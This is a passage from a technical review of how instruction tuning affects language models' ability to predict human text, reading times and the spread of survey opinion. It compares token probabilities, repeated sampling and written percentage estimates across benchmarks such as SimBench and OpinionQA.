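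Neither Li and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues refit the temperature. The tuned Qwen3 models have perplexities of 3 to 4 on their own Reddit replies and 86 to 130 on people's, and much of the rise is probably due to overconfidence. Li and colleagues did test the ranking of words directly, using a version of the Shannon game. A model guesses the last word of a story passage, and its score is the number of wrong words it ranks above the right one. The average score rose from 7.6 in the base model to 10.0 after tuning for Llama 2 7B, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B model.

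The 70B model's exact-match rate barely moved, from 67.6% to 66.5%, while the 7B model's fell from 68.4% to 56.7%. Uniform sharpening would have left both rates unchanged, so it can't be the full explanation. In the larger model, the damage seems to be among words that are possible but not the most likely. Binz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that tuned models' most likely answer matched people's choices less often than before, which wouldn't happen if tuning had only made the models more deterministic.

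### Reading times

Human reading times offer a further check on a model's probabilities. Readers slow down at words they did not expect, and psycholinguists predict the delay from a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under a language model. If a tuned model's probabilities still resemble human expectations, its surprisals should predict reading times about as well as its base model's do.

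Older evidence suggests that instruction tuning does not help models predict human reading times. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) finds that instruction-tuned models predict English reading times worse than base models with equivalent perplexity. Because the models are matched on perplexity, the tuned models' disadvantage cannot simply reflect a higher average loss. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) compares tuned models with their own base versions on natural stories and reports the milder result that tuning generally brings no improvement.

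Reading times are a poor substitute for perplexity, since better predictors can fit them worse. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh, 2023) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Most models of modern size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. With more training, their perplexity kept falling but the fit got worse. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) trained models to fit reading times, and their next-word prediction got worse. A reader has limited memory and has read far less than any language model, so matching one person's expectations while reading is a different goal from matching the distribution of everything people write.

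## Matching the spread of opinion in a population

Perplexity compares a model with one continuation at a time, because people rarely write many continuations of the same passage. But a pollster can put one multiple-choice question to thousands of people, and the share choosing each answer estimates the probability that a model predicting those people should assign to it. A researcher gives the model the question and a description of the respondents, then measures how far the model's probabilities for the answers are from the human shares.

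One common measure is total variation distance (TVD). For human shares P and model probabilities Q,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |P(i) − Q(i)|.

Total variation distance (TVD) is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to make two distributions equal. Suppose people split 40/35/25 over three answers. A model that always picks the first answer is off by 0.60, 0.35 and 0.25. These add up to 1.20, and the TVD is half of that, 0.60. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third has a TVD of 0.083.

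The other measure is Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The KL divergence from people to model is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that someone chose. JSD avoids this because M is above zero wherever P or Q is. It ranges from 0 to about 0.69 with natural logarithms and from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. In the example, the always-first model has a JSD of about 0.27 with natural logarithms, and the uniform guess has one of about 0.005. The first is about 60 times the second, whereas the TVDs differ by a factor of seven, so JSD gives small errors much less weight than TVD does.

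The uniform guess does well here, despite using no information about the people, because they were almost evenly divided. If they had split 90/5/5, its TVD would have been 0.57. A raw distance is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

### Where the test came from

Much of this work goes back to two datasets, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced OpinionQA in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using survey questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Their main finding, as summarised in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), was that the models' answers systematically over-represented some demographic groups and under-represented others. They also found that base models were closer to the human data, as Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues note in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026). GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues,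 extends the idea to survey results from many countries.

### Seven datasets, before and after tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* applies this test to base and instruction-tuned models from three families, on GlobalOpinionQA and six other datasets: a personality inventory, film reviews, tastes in books, opinions on political questions, guesses about which numbers fit a hidden rule, and a synthetic task of random draws from an urn. Each prompt described the setting and asked the question, with no worked examples. The researchers read the probability of every valid answer directly from the model, rescaled them to sum to one, and computed the JSD from the target. Each arrow in the table points from the base model's score to the instruction-tuned model's.

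| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality inventory | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Film reviews | 0.032 → 0.134 | 0.028 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.086 |
| Tastes in books | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Urn draws | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |
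| Political opinions | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
| Number game | 0.049 → 0.138 | 0.043 → 0.131 | 0.060 → 0.094 |

The tuned model is further from the target in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception is Llama on the urn task, the one dataset without human answers. The Llama pair also shows the smallest increase in distance on most of the other datasets, so the effect of tuning varies with the developer's recipe, as it did for perplexity. *Spectrum Tuning* attributes most of the increase to tuned models concentrating their probability on very few answers.

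### Probability on valid answers

Rescaling the probabilities hides how often base models fail to answer. Suppose a base model gives the three answers in the earlier example probabilities of 0.20, 0.175 and 0.125. The remaining 0.5 goes to non-answers, such as a line break or another question. After rescaling, the shares are exactly 40/35/25 and the JSD is zero.

*Spectrum Tuning* therefore also reports coverage, the total probability a model puts on valid answers before rescaling. Coverage was only about 50% for base models and nearly 100% for instruction-tuned models. So a tuned model is much better than its base model at keeping to the answers the context allows, but worse at dividing its probability among them. Anyone sampling from the base model has to discard about half of its outputs.

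But low coverage is at least partly an effect of the prompt. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) labelled each answer with a letter, told the model to reply with one of the options, and ended the prompt with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket. In that format, even a base model with half a billion parameters put as much as 98% of its probability on the listed letters. An opening bracket after a list of lettered options makes a letter by far the most likely continuation, so a base model can have high coverage if the context looks like a document in which an answer comes next.

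### SimBench

SimBench is the largest test of this kind. Hu and colleagues built it by converting 20 datasets into one multiple-choice format. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, factual quizzes and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases, each about the general population of one dataset. The other part has 6,343 test cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, and uses only the five surveys with enough respondents.

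The score measures improvement over a uniform guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / average TVD(people, uniform)).

A perfect match scores 100. The denominator is an average over the whole dataset, because dividing by each question's own distance would produce extreme scores when people are nearly evenly split. On the 40/35/25 question, for example, the always-first model would score −620. With a denominator of 0.335, the average over SimBench's general-population part, it scores −79 and the uniform guess scores 75. The uniform guess scores below zero on lopsided questions, which brings its average to zero.

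Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Thirty-four models scored below 20, including ten below zero, which is worse than guessing uniformly. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Letting models reason before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5, and o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort.

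The top models did best on stated opinions, scoring up to about 60 on OpinionQA, and worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. On Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and ratings of jokes, they often did worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training inhibits models from representing unusual or disapproved views. But all five models in that breakdown are tuned, so the results don't show whether their base models would have done better.

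Many tuned models outscored their own base models, which seems to contradict *Spectrum Tuning*. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, rose from 13.3 to 27.6 after tuning. The main reason is the readout, the way a distribution is taken from a model. Hu and colleagues took base models' distributions from token probabilities but asked tuned models to write down percentages, a method under which tuned models do far better. Their comparisons therefore show how well each kind of model does with a method that suits it, but don't isolate the effect of tuning on the model's own probabilities.

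SimBench scores also reflect knowledge. Across eight models, they had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained on more text about public opinion can state more accurate percentages even if its own answers never vary.

### Disagreement and the effect of tuning

The gain from tuning depends strongly on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the answers. The 40/35/25 split has a value of 0.98. They grouped questions by entropy and calculated how much the score changed from the base model to its tuned version for 13 pairs of models. Tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8,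 and became a loss above that. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94.

This high correlation is between averages over many questions, and results for individual questions vary much more. In a regression on individual questions, human entropy, model and dataset together explained only 17% of the variance in TVD.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the objective of reward training, which favours concentrating on one good response. This explanation fits less well than it seems to, because the tuned models were writing percentages. A model that always wrote "A: 50, B: 50" would have concentrated entirely on one response while still describing an even split of opinion.

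Base models' advantage on divided questions may also come partly from giving nearly uniform answers without any information about how opinion is divided. A uniform guess scores well where people disagree and badly where they agree, so any well-informed model would show a large gain over it at low entropy and a small gain or a loss at high entropy. Some of the base models scored hardly better than a uniform guess. On the general-population part, the base Llama 3.1 70B had an average TVD of 0.331, against 0.335 for the uniform guess.

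Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate the helpful and harmful effects of instruction tuning. This method splits a treatment's effect into an indirect part, which works through an intermediate variable, and a direct part, which is the remainder. The intermediate variable here was the entropy of the model's predictions. In one regression, tuning lowered this entropy by 0.11. In another, with tuning held fixed, each additional unit of entropy was associated with an increase of 15.6 points. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. The direct effect was +6.46 points, for a total of +4.72. Both regressions controlled for human disagreement, model family and dataset.

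Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect mostly to better instruction-following. But it includes every difference between the two kinds of model apart from entropy, including the switch from token probabilities to written percentages. The indirect effect is easier to interpret. It means that tuned models gave answers that were too concentrated even when describing other people. The loss is small compared with the drops in the *Spectrum Tuning* table, probably because writing percentages avoids most of the problem.

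The comparison with Centaur, the Llama model tuned on psychological experiments, supports the same conclusion. The base Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2, Centaur 8.5 and Meta's instruction-tuned version 16.6. The instruction-tuned model did best where people agreed, whereas Centaur, like the base model, did better as disagreement grew. At 8 billion parameters, the base model scored 4.1, the smaller version of Centaur 14.5 and the instruction-tuned version −0.2. Training on people's choices therefore raised the score at both sizes, while general instruction tuning raised it only for the larger model.

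### Newer models

SimBench tested models from early 2025 or before. The closest thing to an update is *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests 16 recent models on 961 questions. Of these questions, 940 come from SimBench's datasets, but the paper uses a different scale.

Bang and colleagues count a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. For a question with human shares θₖ, a sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where V = 1 − Σ θₖ². In the 40/35/25 example, V is 0.655, so the always-first model, with a squared error of 0.545, is worth 1.2 respondents on that question. The uniform guess has a squared error of 0.0117 and is worth 56, but it does much worse on lopsided questions, so it is worth only 4.4 over all 961 questions.

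The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, estimated opinion as accurately as a random sample of 23.2 respondents would. GPT-6 Astra was equivalent to 20.7 respondents, and five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters were each equivalent to between 6 and 8. Claude Fable 5.2's typical (root-mean-square) error was thus about 56% below that of a uniform guess. This figure isn't directly comparable to SimBench's 40.8, which averages absolute errors and includes harder tasks than surveys.

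Some of the models had probably seen the published survey results. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six surveys. So Bang and colleagues also collected 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after the models' training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and they were worth 7 to 49 respondents. But these polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On African and Latin American surveys, even the best model was worth only 17 respondents.

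Most of these models wrote percentages, but Bang and colleagues used token probabilities for the three smallest. The raw probabilities were worth 1.8, 3.9 and 1.3 respondents, all below the uniform guess. Using other surveys, they then fitted a temperature and a correction for answers such as "don't know", which raised the values to 6.2, 7.0 and 7.1. Much of the mismatch was therefore miscalibration that two constants could correct, but even with these corrections the models were only slightly better than a uniform guess. The study includes no matched pairs of base and tuned models, so it measures how well current assistants do this task but not how tuning affected them.

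### Matching the total without the groups

A model can match a population while ignoring who is answering, like the model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.5 in every diary. If 70% of one group and 30% of an equally large group favour a policy, a model that predicts 50% for everyone has a TVD of zero for the population and 0.20 for each group. For broad groups, this strategy is hard to beat. Bang and colleagues used a poll's overall result as the prediction for both men and women, and found it as accurate as polling 179 people from the group. The best model, when asked about men and women without seeing any results, was as accurate as polling 34.

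On SimBench, Hu and colleagues compared five leading models' scores for specific groups with their scores for the general population on the same questions. All five did worse on groups, by between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points. It was about 5 points for political affiliation and for religion, and under 2 for age and gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller. But a small drop is weak evidence that a model responds to the description of a group. If men and women give nearly the same answers, for example, a model can ignore gender and score almost as well.

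A better check is whether a model's predictions for different groups differ as much as the groups' real answers do. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested this with 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey and six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. Three base models and their tuned versions gave free-text answers as members of each group, and another model matched these to the survey's options. The researchers calculated the total variation distance (TVD) between the answers of every pair of groups, both for people and for models.

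In the base models, the distances between groups averaged about 70% of the human distances, and their ranking agreed fairly well with the human one (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75). In the tuned models, the distances were about twice as large as in people, and the rank correlations were lower, at 0.35 to 0.59. The tuned models responded to the group labels but exaggerated the differences between groups.

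Loss of variety within groups could produce this exaggeration by itself. If one group splits 60/40 and another 40/60, they are 0.20 apart, but a model that gives every member the group's majority answer puts them 1.0 apart. The two kinds of model also received different prompts. Base models saw a transcript in which the participant had just said "I am a Democrat", whereas tuned models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute.

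### Individuals and the limits of survey answers

Matching a distribution is also different from predicting each person's answer well. Suppose every respondent has a 60% chance of saying yes and nothing in their profiles helps predict who will. Guessing "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time but has a TVD of 0.40. Guessing "yes" for a random 60% of them matches the distribution but is right only 52% of the time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) found this conflict in practice. Matching the distribution is the right goal for a predictor, but a researcher who wants to know what one particular person thinks may prefer accuracy on individuals.

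Matching the human distribution on each question separately does not make the answers coherent as a set. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a Qwen model came relatively close to the human distributions on one questionnaire but frequently contradicted itself on another. All nine models tested also left out answer categories that people use in the European Social Survey. Such omissions can be hard to detect from an overall distance, because leaving out a category that 3% of people choose adds at most 0.03 to the TVD.

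Survey answers are also a narrow kind of text. The options are fixed, the reply may be a single letter, and the score doesn't cover how a respondent would explain the answer. Multiple-choice questions in a training corpus often come from exams, where one answer is correct. A base model that treats a survey question like an exam question will therefore concentrate its probability on one option for a reason unrelated to public opinion.

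The people in a survey also differ from the people who wrote the training text. Pollsters try to represent a whole population, including people who never write online, and some of the benchmark surveys are years older than the models. If the prompt contains only the question, a perfect predictor of text would give the answers found in the kinds of document where that question appears. Those answers could differ from the survey's results, so the gap between a base model's answers and the survey's results may partly reflect who wrote the training text and when.

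## Sampling from a distribution and describing it

How well a tuned model appears to match people's answers depends heavily on which of three methods researchers use to read out its distribution. They can give the model a question with lettered options and record the probability of each letter as the next token. They can ask the question in a few hundred separate calls and count the answers. Or they can ask the model for a written description, such as "A: 70%, B: 30%", and take the percentages as its distribution.

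If the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, token probabilities and repeated samples should agree, apart from sampling noise. They can differ if the model reasons before it answers, because it may already have chosen an option in its reasoning, as Gu, De and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. The model's written description of the distribution need not match the token probabilities in either case.

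### How the readout changes a ranking

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares readouts on political opinions, opinions in different countries and people's interest in reading particular books. The models had to answer as members of a group, such as Democrats. The table gives the average total variation distance (TVD) from the group's real answers. The second column uses token probabilities rescaled with a fitted temperature, and the third uses 30 answers requested in a single call.

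| Model | Token probabilities | Same, rescaled | List of 30 answers | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

A uniform guess scored 0.363, where lower is better. All three models did worse than that when measured by their token probabilities, and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4. When the models wrote out percentages instead, all three did better than the uniform guess, and GPT-4 did best. But the best written estimates were only a little better than those of crowd workers guessing what other people think. On two of the datasets, GPT-4 scored 0.204 and the crowd workers scored 0.250.

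The list of answers is harder to interpret because thirty draws rarely reproduce a distribution exactly. Meister and colleagues calculate that even a perfect sampler would score 0.115, so part of the gap between listing and describing is sampling noise.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar check for SimBench. Written percentages scored higher than token probabilities for every tuned model they tested, and many of the token-probability scores were far below zero, which is the score of a uniform guess. If they had used token probabilities for every model, tuning would have appeared to do great damage.

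### The same answer every time

The most detailed study of this gap is by Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate calls it answered A every time, and when they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. The instruction clearly affected the model's output, but the model used the numbers only to pick the likelier answer.

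GPT-4o also did badly without a specified mixture. When asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

Newer models vary on the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in every call, while GPT-5.4 returned 59 different integers and gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls. But GPT-5.4 was still far from most of the specified mixtures. Such failures could matter in practice. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. It inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who had watched it for a while would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random guard.

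A model that predicts human replies well could still miss the distribution specified in these tests, because a person asked for a single answer from a 70/30 mixture might well say A, and people have favourite numbers too. Base models also miss the specified distribution, but by less than tuned models. In the three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the average TVD over five specified distributions was 0.19 to 0.20 for base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their tuned versions. In a fourth family, it grew with each stage of post-training.

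### Why temperature doesn't repair it

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the logits of two tokens differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are exp(g/T). With the 70/30 instruction, GPT-4o's logits for A and B differed by 14.75, which means odds of about 2.5 million to one at a temperature of 1. Getting odds of 7 to 3 requires

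T = 14.75 / ln(7/3) ≈ 17.

Even at a temperature of 2, the maximum OpenAI's interface allows, B would appear only about once in 1,600 answers. The gap was 6.50 without the instruction, so asking for a mixture concentrated the model's output more on one answer.

Removing the limit wouldn't help much, because temperature flattens the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, not just the two answers. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 50 below A's. At a temperature of 17.4, the model would then produce A or B only about once in 4,000 attempts. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10, but the samples still failed statistical tests against the target, and the models increasingly broke the required answer format.

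A researcher who can see the probabilities can avoid this by applying the temperature only to the listed options. The rescaled column in the table above uses this method, which brought GPT-4 from 0.550 to 0.273 but barely helped Llama. Rescaling also can't reverse a preference for the wrong answer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. No temperature can bring that below 50%. Over 100 specified distributions, even using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each one removed only 19% of the model's sampling error.

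### Ten prompts

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with five targets: a uniform choice among five options, a fair coin, the 70/30 mixture and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, including a plain request, a report of the model's own bias, twenty example draws and several kinds of reasoning. Their average TVDs ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. Of the other two prompts, one asked for a list of 20 draws and the other for percentages, and both scored 0.03. By the usual formula for sampling error, a perfect sampler would average about 0.04 with 200 draws, so neither could have done noticeably better.

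One of the failed prompts shows that the difficulty lies in generating random numbers. GPT-4o had to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied this rule correctly every time, but its "random" numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

Jang and colleagues classify their list of 20 draws as description, although its many answers make it look like sampling. Meister and colleagues classify their list of 30 as sampling. The evidence from Jang and colleagues supports their own classification. GPT-4o wrote its 20 answers in almost the same order in every call, which would not happen with independent draws, and it tended to alternate heads and tails for the fair coin. When they asked for a list of only one draw, the earlier failure returned in full.

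The low score for description is less impressive than it looks, because the model could write "A: 70%, B: 30%" just by repeating the target from the prompt. Some small models fail even at this. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could name the type of distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six types, but when Arabi and colleagues asked it to list possible outcomes with their probabilities, the typical TVD was 0.71.

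### Real survey questions

A survey question given without its results is a better test of knowledge. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from OpinionQA, each with five ordered answers, and compared two ways of estimating how Americans had responded. In persona sampling, GPT-4o answered each question 100 times, each time as a different person with a given race, sex, age, education, income and party. In description, it wrote percentages for the whole population in a single call, without personas. The average TVD was 0.46 for persona sampling and 0.22 for description.

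Much of the difference arises because each persona's answers vary too little. On a smaller set of questions, the same persona was asked the same question 50 times, and in 57 of 100 cases the answer never changed. Real people who share six demographic traits disagree far more. Personas modelled on the people who had actually answered each question did no better, with a TVD of 0.48, so the choice of personas doesn't explain the difference. Description's advantage also wasn't limited to questions that the model knew well, since its 25 worst descriptions still had an average TVD of 0.34, against 0.49 for persona sampling.

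Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person, so a single description of the population isn't enough. For these, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt. Each call randomly picks one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona. This lowered the average TVD by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, with the same number of calls. In a smaller test, changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words produced about an eighth of the improvement.

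Almost any added variation would bring a collapsed model closer to a spread-out population, but Jang and colleagues found some evidence that the improvement wasn't just noise. The simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans correlated more strongly with the real ones, at 0.68 instead of 0.57. In two open models, the sampled answers also moved towards the percentages that the same model wrote when asked to describe the population, and ended up closer to those than to a uniform distribution.

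The method is useful for surveys, but it doesn't make the model a better predictor. The extra variation comes from the researcher shuffling the prompts, and the model's answer to any one prompt is as fixed as before. The method works only because the order of the options, which should hardly matter, can change the model's answer. On questions with two options, it made one of the three open models tested clearly worse, raising its TVD from 0.15 to 0.22.

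### Describing free text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends description beyond multiple choice. For example, the researchers ask a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke, and use the five jokes as samples.

Their explanation starts from a bias in human ratings. Across 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to prefer the one that a base model found more probable. If the reward is a response's true quality plus α times its log-probability under the base model, the formula for the optimum of reward training becomes

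p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + αβ) exp(β r_true(y)).

The exponent sharpens the base model's distribution even among equally good responses. If α = 0.5 and β = 10, the exponent is 6, and a 60/40 split between two equally good jokes becomes 92/8. But Zhang and colleagues argue that what the model collapses to depends on the request. When asked for one joke, its most probable reply is a single stereotyped joke, but when asked for a distribution, it is a list that resembles the variety the base model learned.

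Their most direct evidence comes from asking Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten attempts, its probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The close match is suggestive, but a model could produce similar numbers just from information about which states are large and famous, without any access to its predictions from before post-training.

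A tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B retained 24% of its base model's diversity when asked for one poem at a time and 67% with verbalized sampling. In another test, models played people being urged to donate to a charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies with probabilities, and a program picked one. The resulting donations were closer to real participants' donations than those from ordinary prompting, and GPT-4.1 matched a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations. Its wording was still more complex than people's.

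The probabilities themselves may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked for a plain list and 87% when it also had to give probabilities.

### Does describing count?

Jang and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of distributions is intact and that tuning damaged only its ability to produce one calibrated answer at a time. The OpinionQA result supports this conclusion, because GPT-4o had to get its percentages from something it had learned. An experiment by Arabi and colleagues also supports it. After a few hours of training on sampling from stated distributions, their small model also sampled better when it had to infer the probabilities from context. For multiple-choice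 questions, a random number generator can easily make up for the loss by drawing answers from the percentages the model writes.

The opposing view is that an assistant reporting a forecast differs from a model whose outputs are themselves predictions. A historian may know roughly how often newspapers of the 1920s praised a politician and still be unable to write a page that would pass for one of theirs. Hubinger and colleagues propose conditioning a predictor on a researcher's circumstances, which requires it to produce the researcher's work rather than estimate what that work might contain. Reward training can also shape forecasts, as it can any other output. If raters prefer flattering answers, they may prefer flattering estimates of what people think.

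The difference between sampling from a distribution and describing it is easy to see with long text. A typical 50-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶ under a model with a perplexity of 13. If an assistant writes "0.2" beside such a reply, the number is at best the share of replies of that general kind, not the probability of those exact words, and somebody has to decide what the kinds are. A base model doesn't need these categories, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation.

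To show that tuning damaged only sampling, its defenders would need evidence that the tuned model's descriptions respond to context as a predictor's probabilities do. After one entry of "rain" in an unsigned diary, for example, the model should write a 68% probability of "rain" for the next entry, without being told how to calculate it. They could also stop ordinary documents at random points, have the tuned model write probabilities for the next word, and compare its log loss with the base model's. For longer text, a program could repeatedly ask the model for possible next sentences with probabilities, draw one and continue. The finished documents would have to be as hard to tell from human writing as the base model's are. The experiment with charity conversations comes closest to this test, but it compared donations and general features of style, not how well the model predicted what each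 person wrote.

Base models also describe distributions more accurately than they sample from them, so that gap alone doesn't prove the critics' case. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an average TVD of 0.19 when it sampled from the five specified distributions and 0.08 when it listed 20 draws. Critics would have to find clues, such as unstated signs of who wrote a text, that correctly shift a base model's probabilities but not its tuned version's written forecasts, or show that the forecasts err in the direction raters reward. If they could do neither, describing a distribution and then drawing from it would be a slow but adequate way to recover a predictor from an assistant, although the assistant's own output probabilities would still not be conditionable.

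## Updating on examples and adopting a stated perspective

A model could match a population's overall answers while making the same predictions for everyone in it. To test whether its predictions respond to a particular person or kind of text, a researcher has to put evidence about that source in the prompt and see what changes. The researcher can give examples of what the source has written or chosen, or state the source's perspective and tell the model to adopt it.

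### Two uses of examples

People first put examples in prompts to get base models to do a task. If a prompt gives three English sentences with French translations and then a fourth English sentence, a French translation probably comes next, so a base model writes one. The examples indicate which of its existing skills the model should use rather than teaching it French, and once that is clear, more examples add little. *Spectrum Tuning* calls this use of examples capability elicitation.

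Examples can also give a model information it couldn't otherwise have. If a prompt contains five emails by a stranger, a model writing the sixth has to work out how long, formal and friendly that person's emails tend to be. *Spectrum Tuning* uses the term in-context steerability only for this ability. The model has to consider many possible sources and shift its probabilities by the right amount as examples arrive, as in the weather diary but with far more than two candidate authors.

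A model's success on tasks that elicit an existing skill is weak evidence that it can update on examples. A model that ignored every example could still translate perfectly if the prompt asked for a translation, but it would write everyone's emails in the same style, even when given samples of each person's writing.

### Spectrum Suite

*Spectrum Tuning* introduces Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, to measure steerability by example. Some tasks consist of interchangeable texts, such as haiku, or of random draws from a distribution. Many others use one person's answers. In one sequence, a respondent to the World Values Survey belongs to no sports club, has no confidence at all in the press, worries a good deal about terrorism and is not very happy. The model must predict each answer from the ones before it.

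Every sequence starts with a description z (though it may say very little), followed by outputs y₁, y₂ and so on. The main measure is

loss on the k-th output = −log P(yₖ | z, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

For a survey, the context also includes the questions. The score for a task is the average loss over the outputs that follow at least one example. Sequences had to fit into 1,024 tokens, so the maximum number of examples ranged from 2 for long political opinions to 55 for short commonsense statements. If the outputs come from a small set of answers, the researchers also report accuracy, which is how often the model's most likely answer matched the person's actual answer.

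They tested the same three pairs of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as in their comparison with population opinion. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept the best. The best format for Gemma and Qwen was a chat prompt explaining that the outputs came from a possibly random process, and for Llama it was the plain format used for the base models. A badly chosen format is therefore less likely to explain these results than it was to explain some of the perplexity comparisons.

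Out of 76 comparisons, accuracy fell significantly after tuning in 35, rose in 7 and showed no significant change in 33. (These counts add up to 75, not 76.) On free-text tasks, the tuned model had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and a lower loss in 2.

As a control, the researchers ran the same experiment on eight ordinary tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, where examples only elicit a skill. Accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so tuning hadn't made the models worse at prompts with examples in general. But this doesn't show that the tuned models were still learning from the examples, because they could often have answered just as well without any.

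The table gives results for five tasks in which the model must produce one person's choices. The number game is the hidden-rule task from the opinion comparison, and the flight choices come from simulated travelers. Each arrow points from the base model's result to the tuned model's.

| Task | Loss, Gemma | Accuracy, Gemma | Calibration error, Gemma | Calibration error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
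| World Values Survey | 1.50 → 4.10 | 42.1% → 40.4% | 0.015 → 0.223 | 0.012 → 0.024 |
| Political statements | 2.50 → 10.5 | 24.4% → 22.4% | 0.069 → 0.239 | 0.084 → 0.055 |
| Number game | 0.705 → 1.80 | 64.3% → 65.6% | 0.029 → 0.163 | 0.024 → 0.017 |
| Flight choices | 1.32 → 4.06 | 41.2% → 40.6% | 0.040 → 0.271 | 0.070 → 0.038 |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 1.62 → 4.94 | 38.0% → 44.6% | 0.041 → 0.194 | 0.075 → 0.049 |

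Tuning greatly increased Gemma's loss but hardly changed its accuracy. On the World Values Survey, the base model's loss of 1.50 means it typically assigned a probability of about 22% to the person's actual answer. The tuned model assigned that answer less than 2%, yet its most probable answer was correct almost as often. Most of the increase in loss on these tasks must therefore come from overconfidence.

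### Calibration

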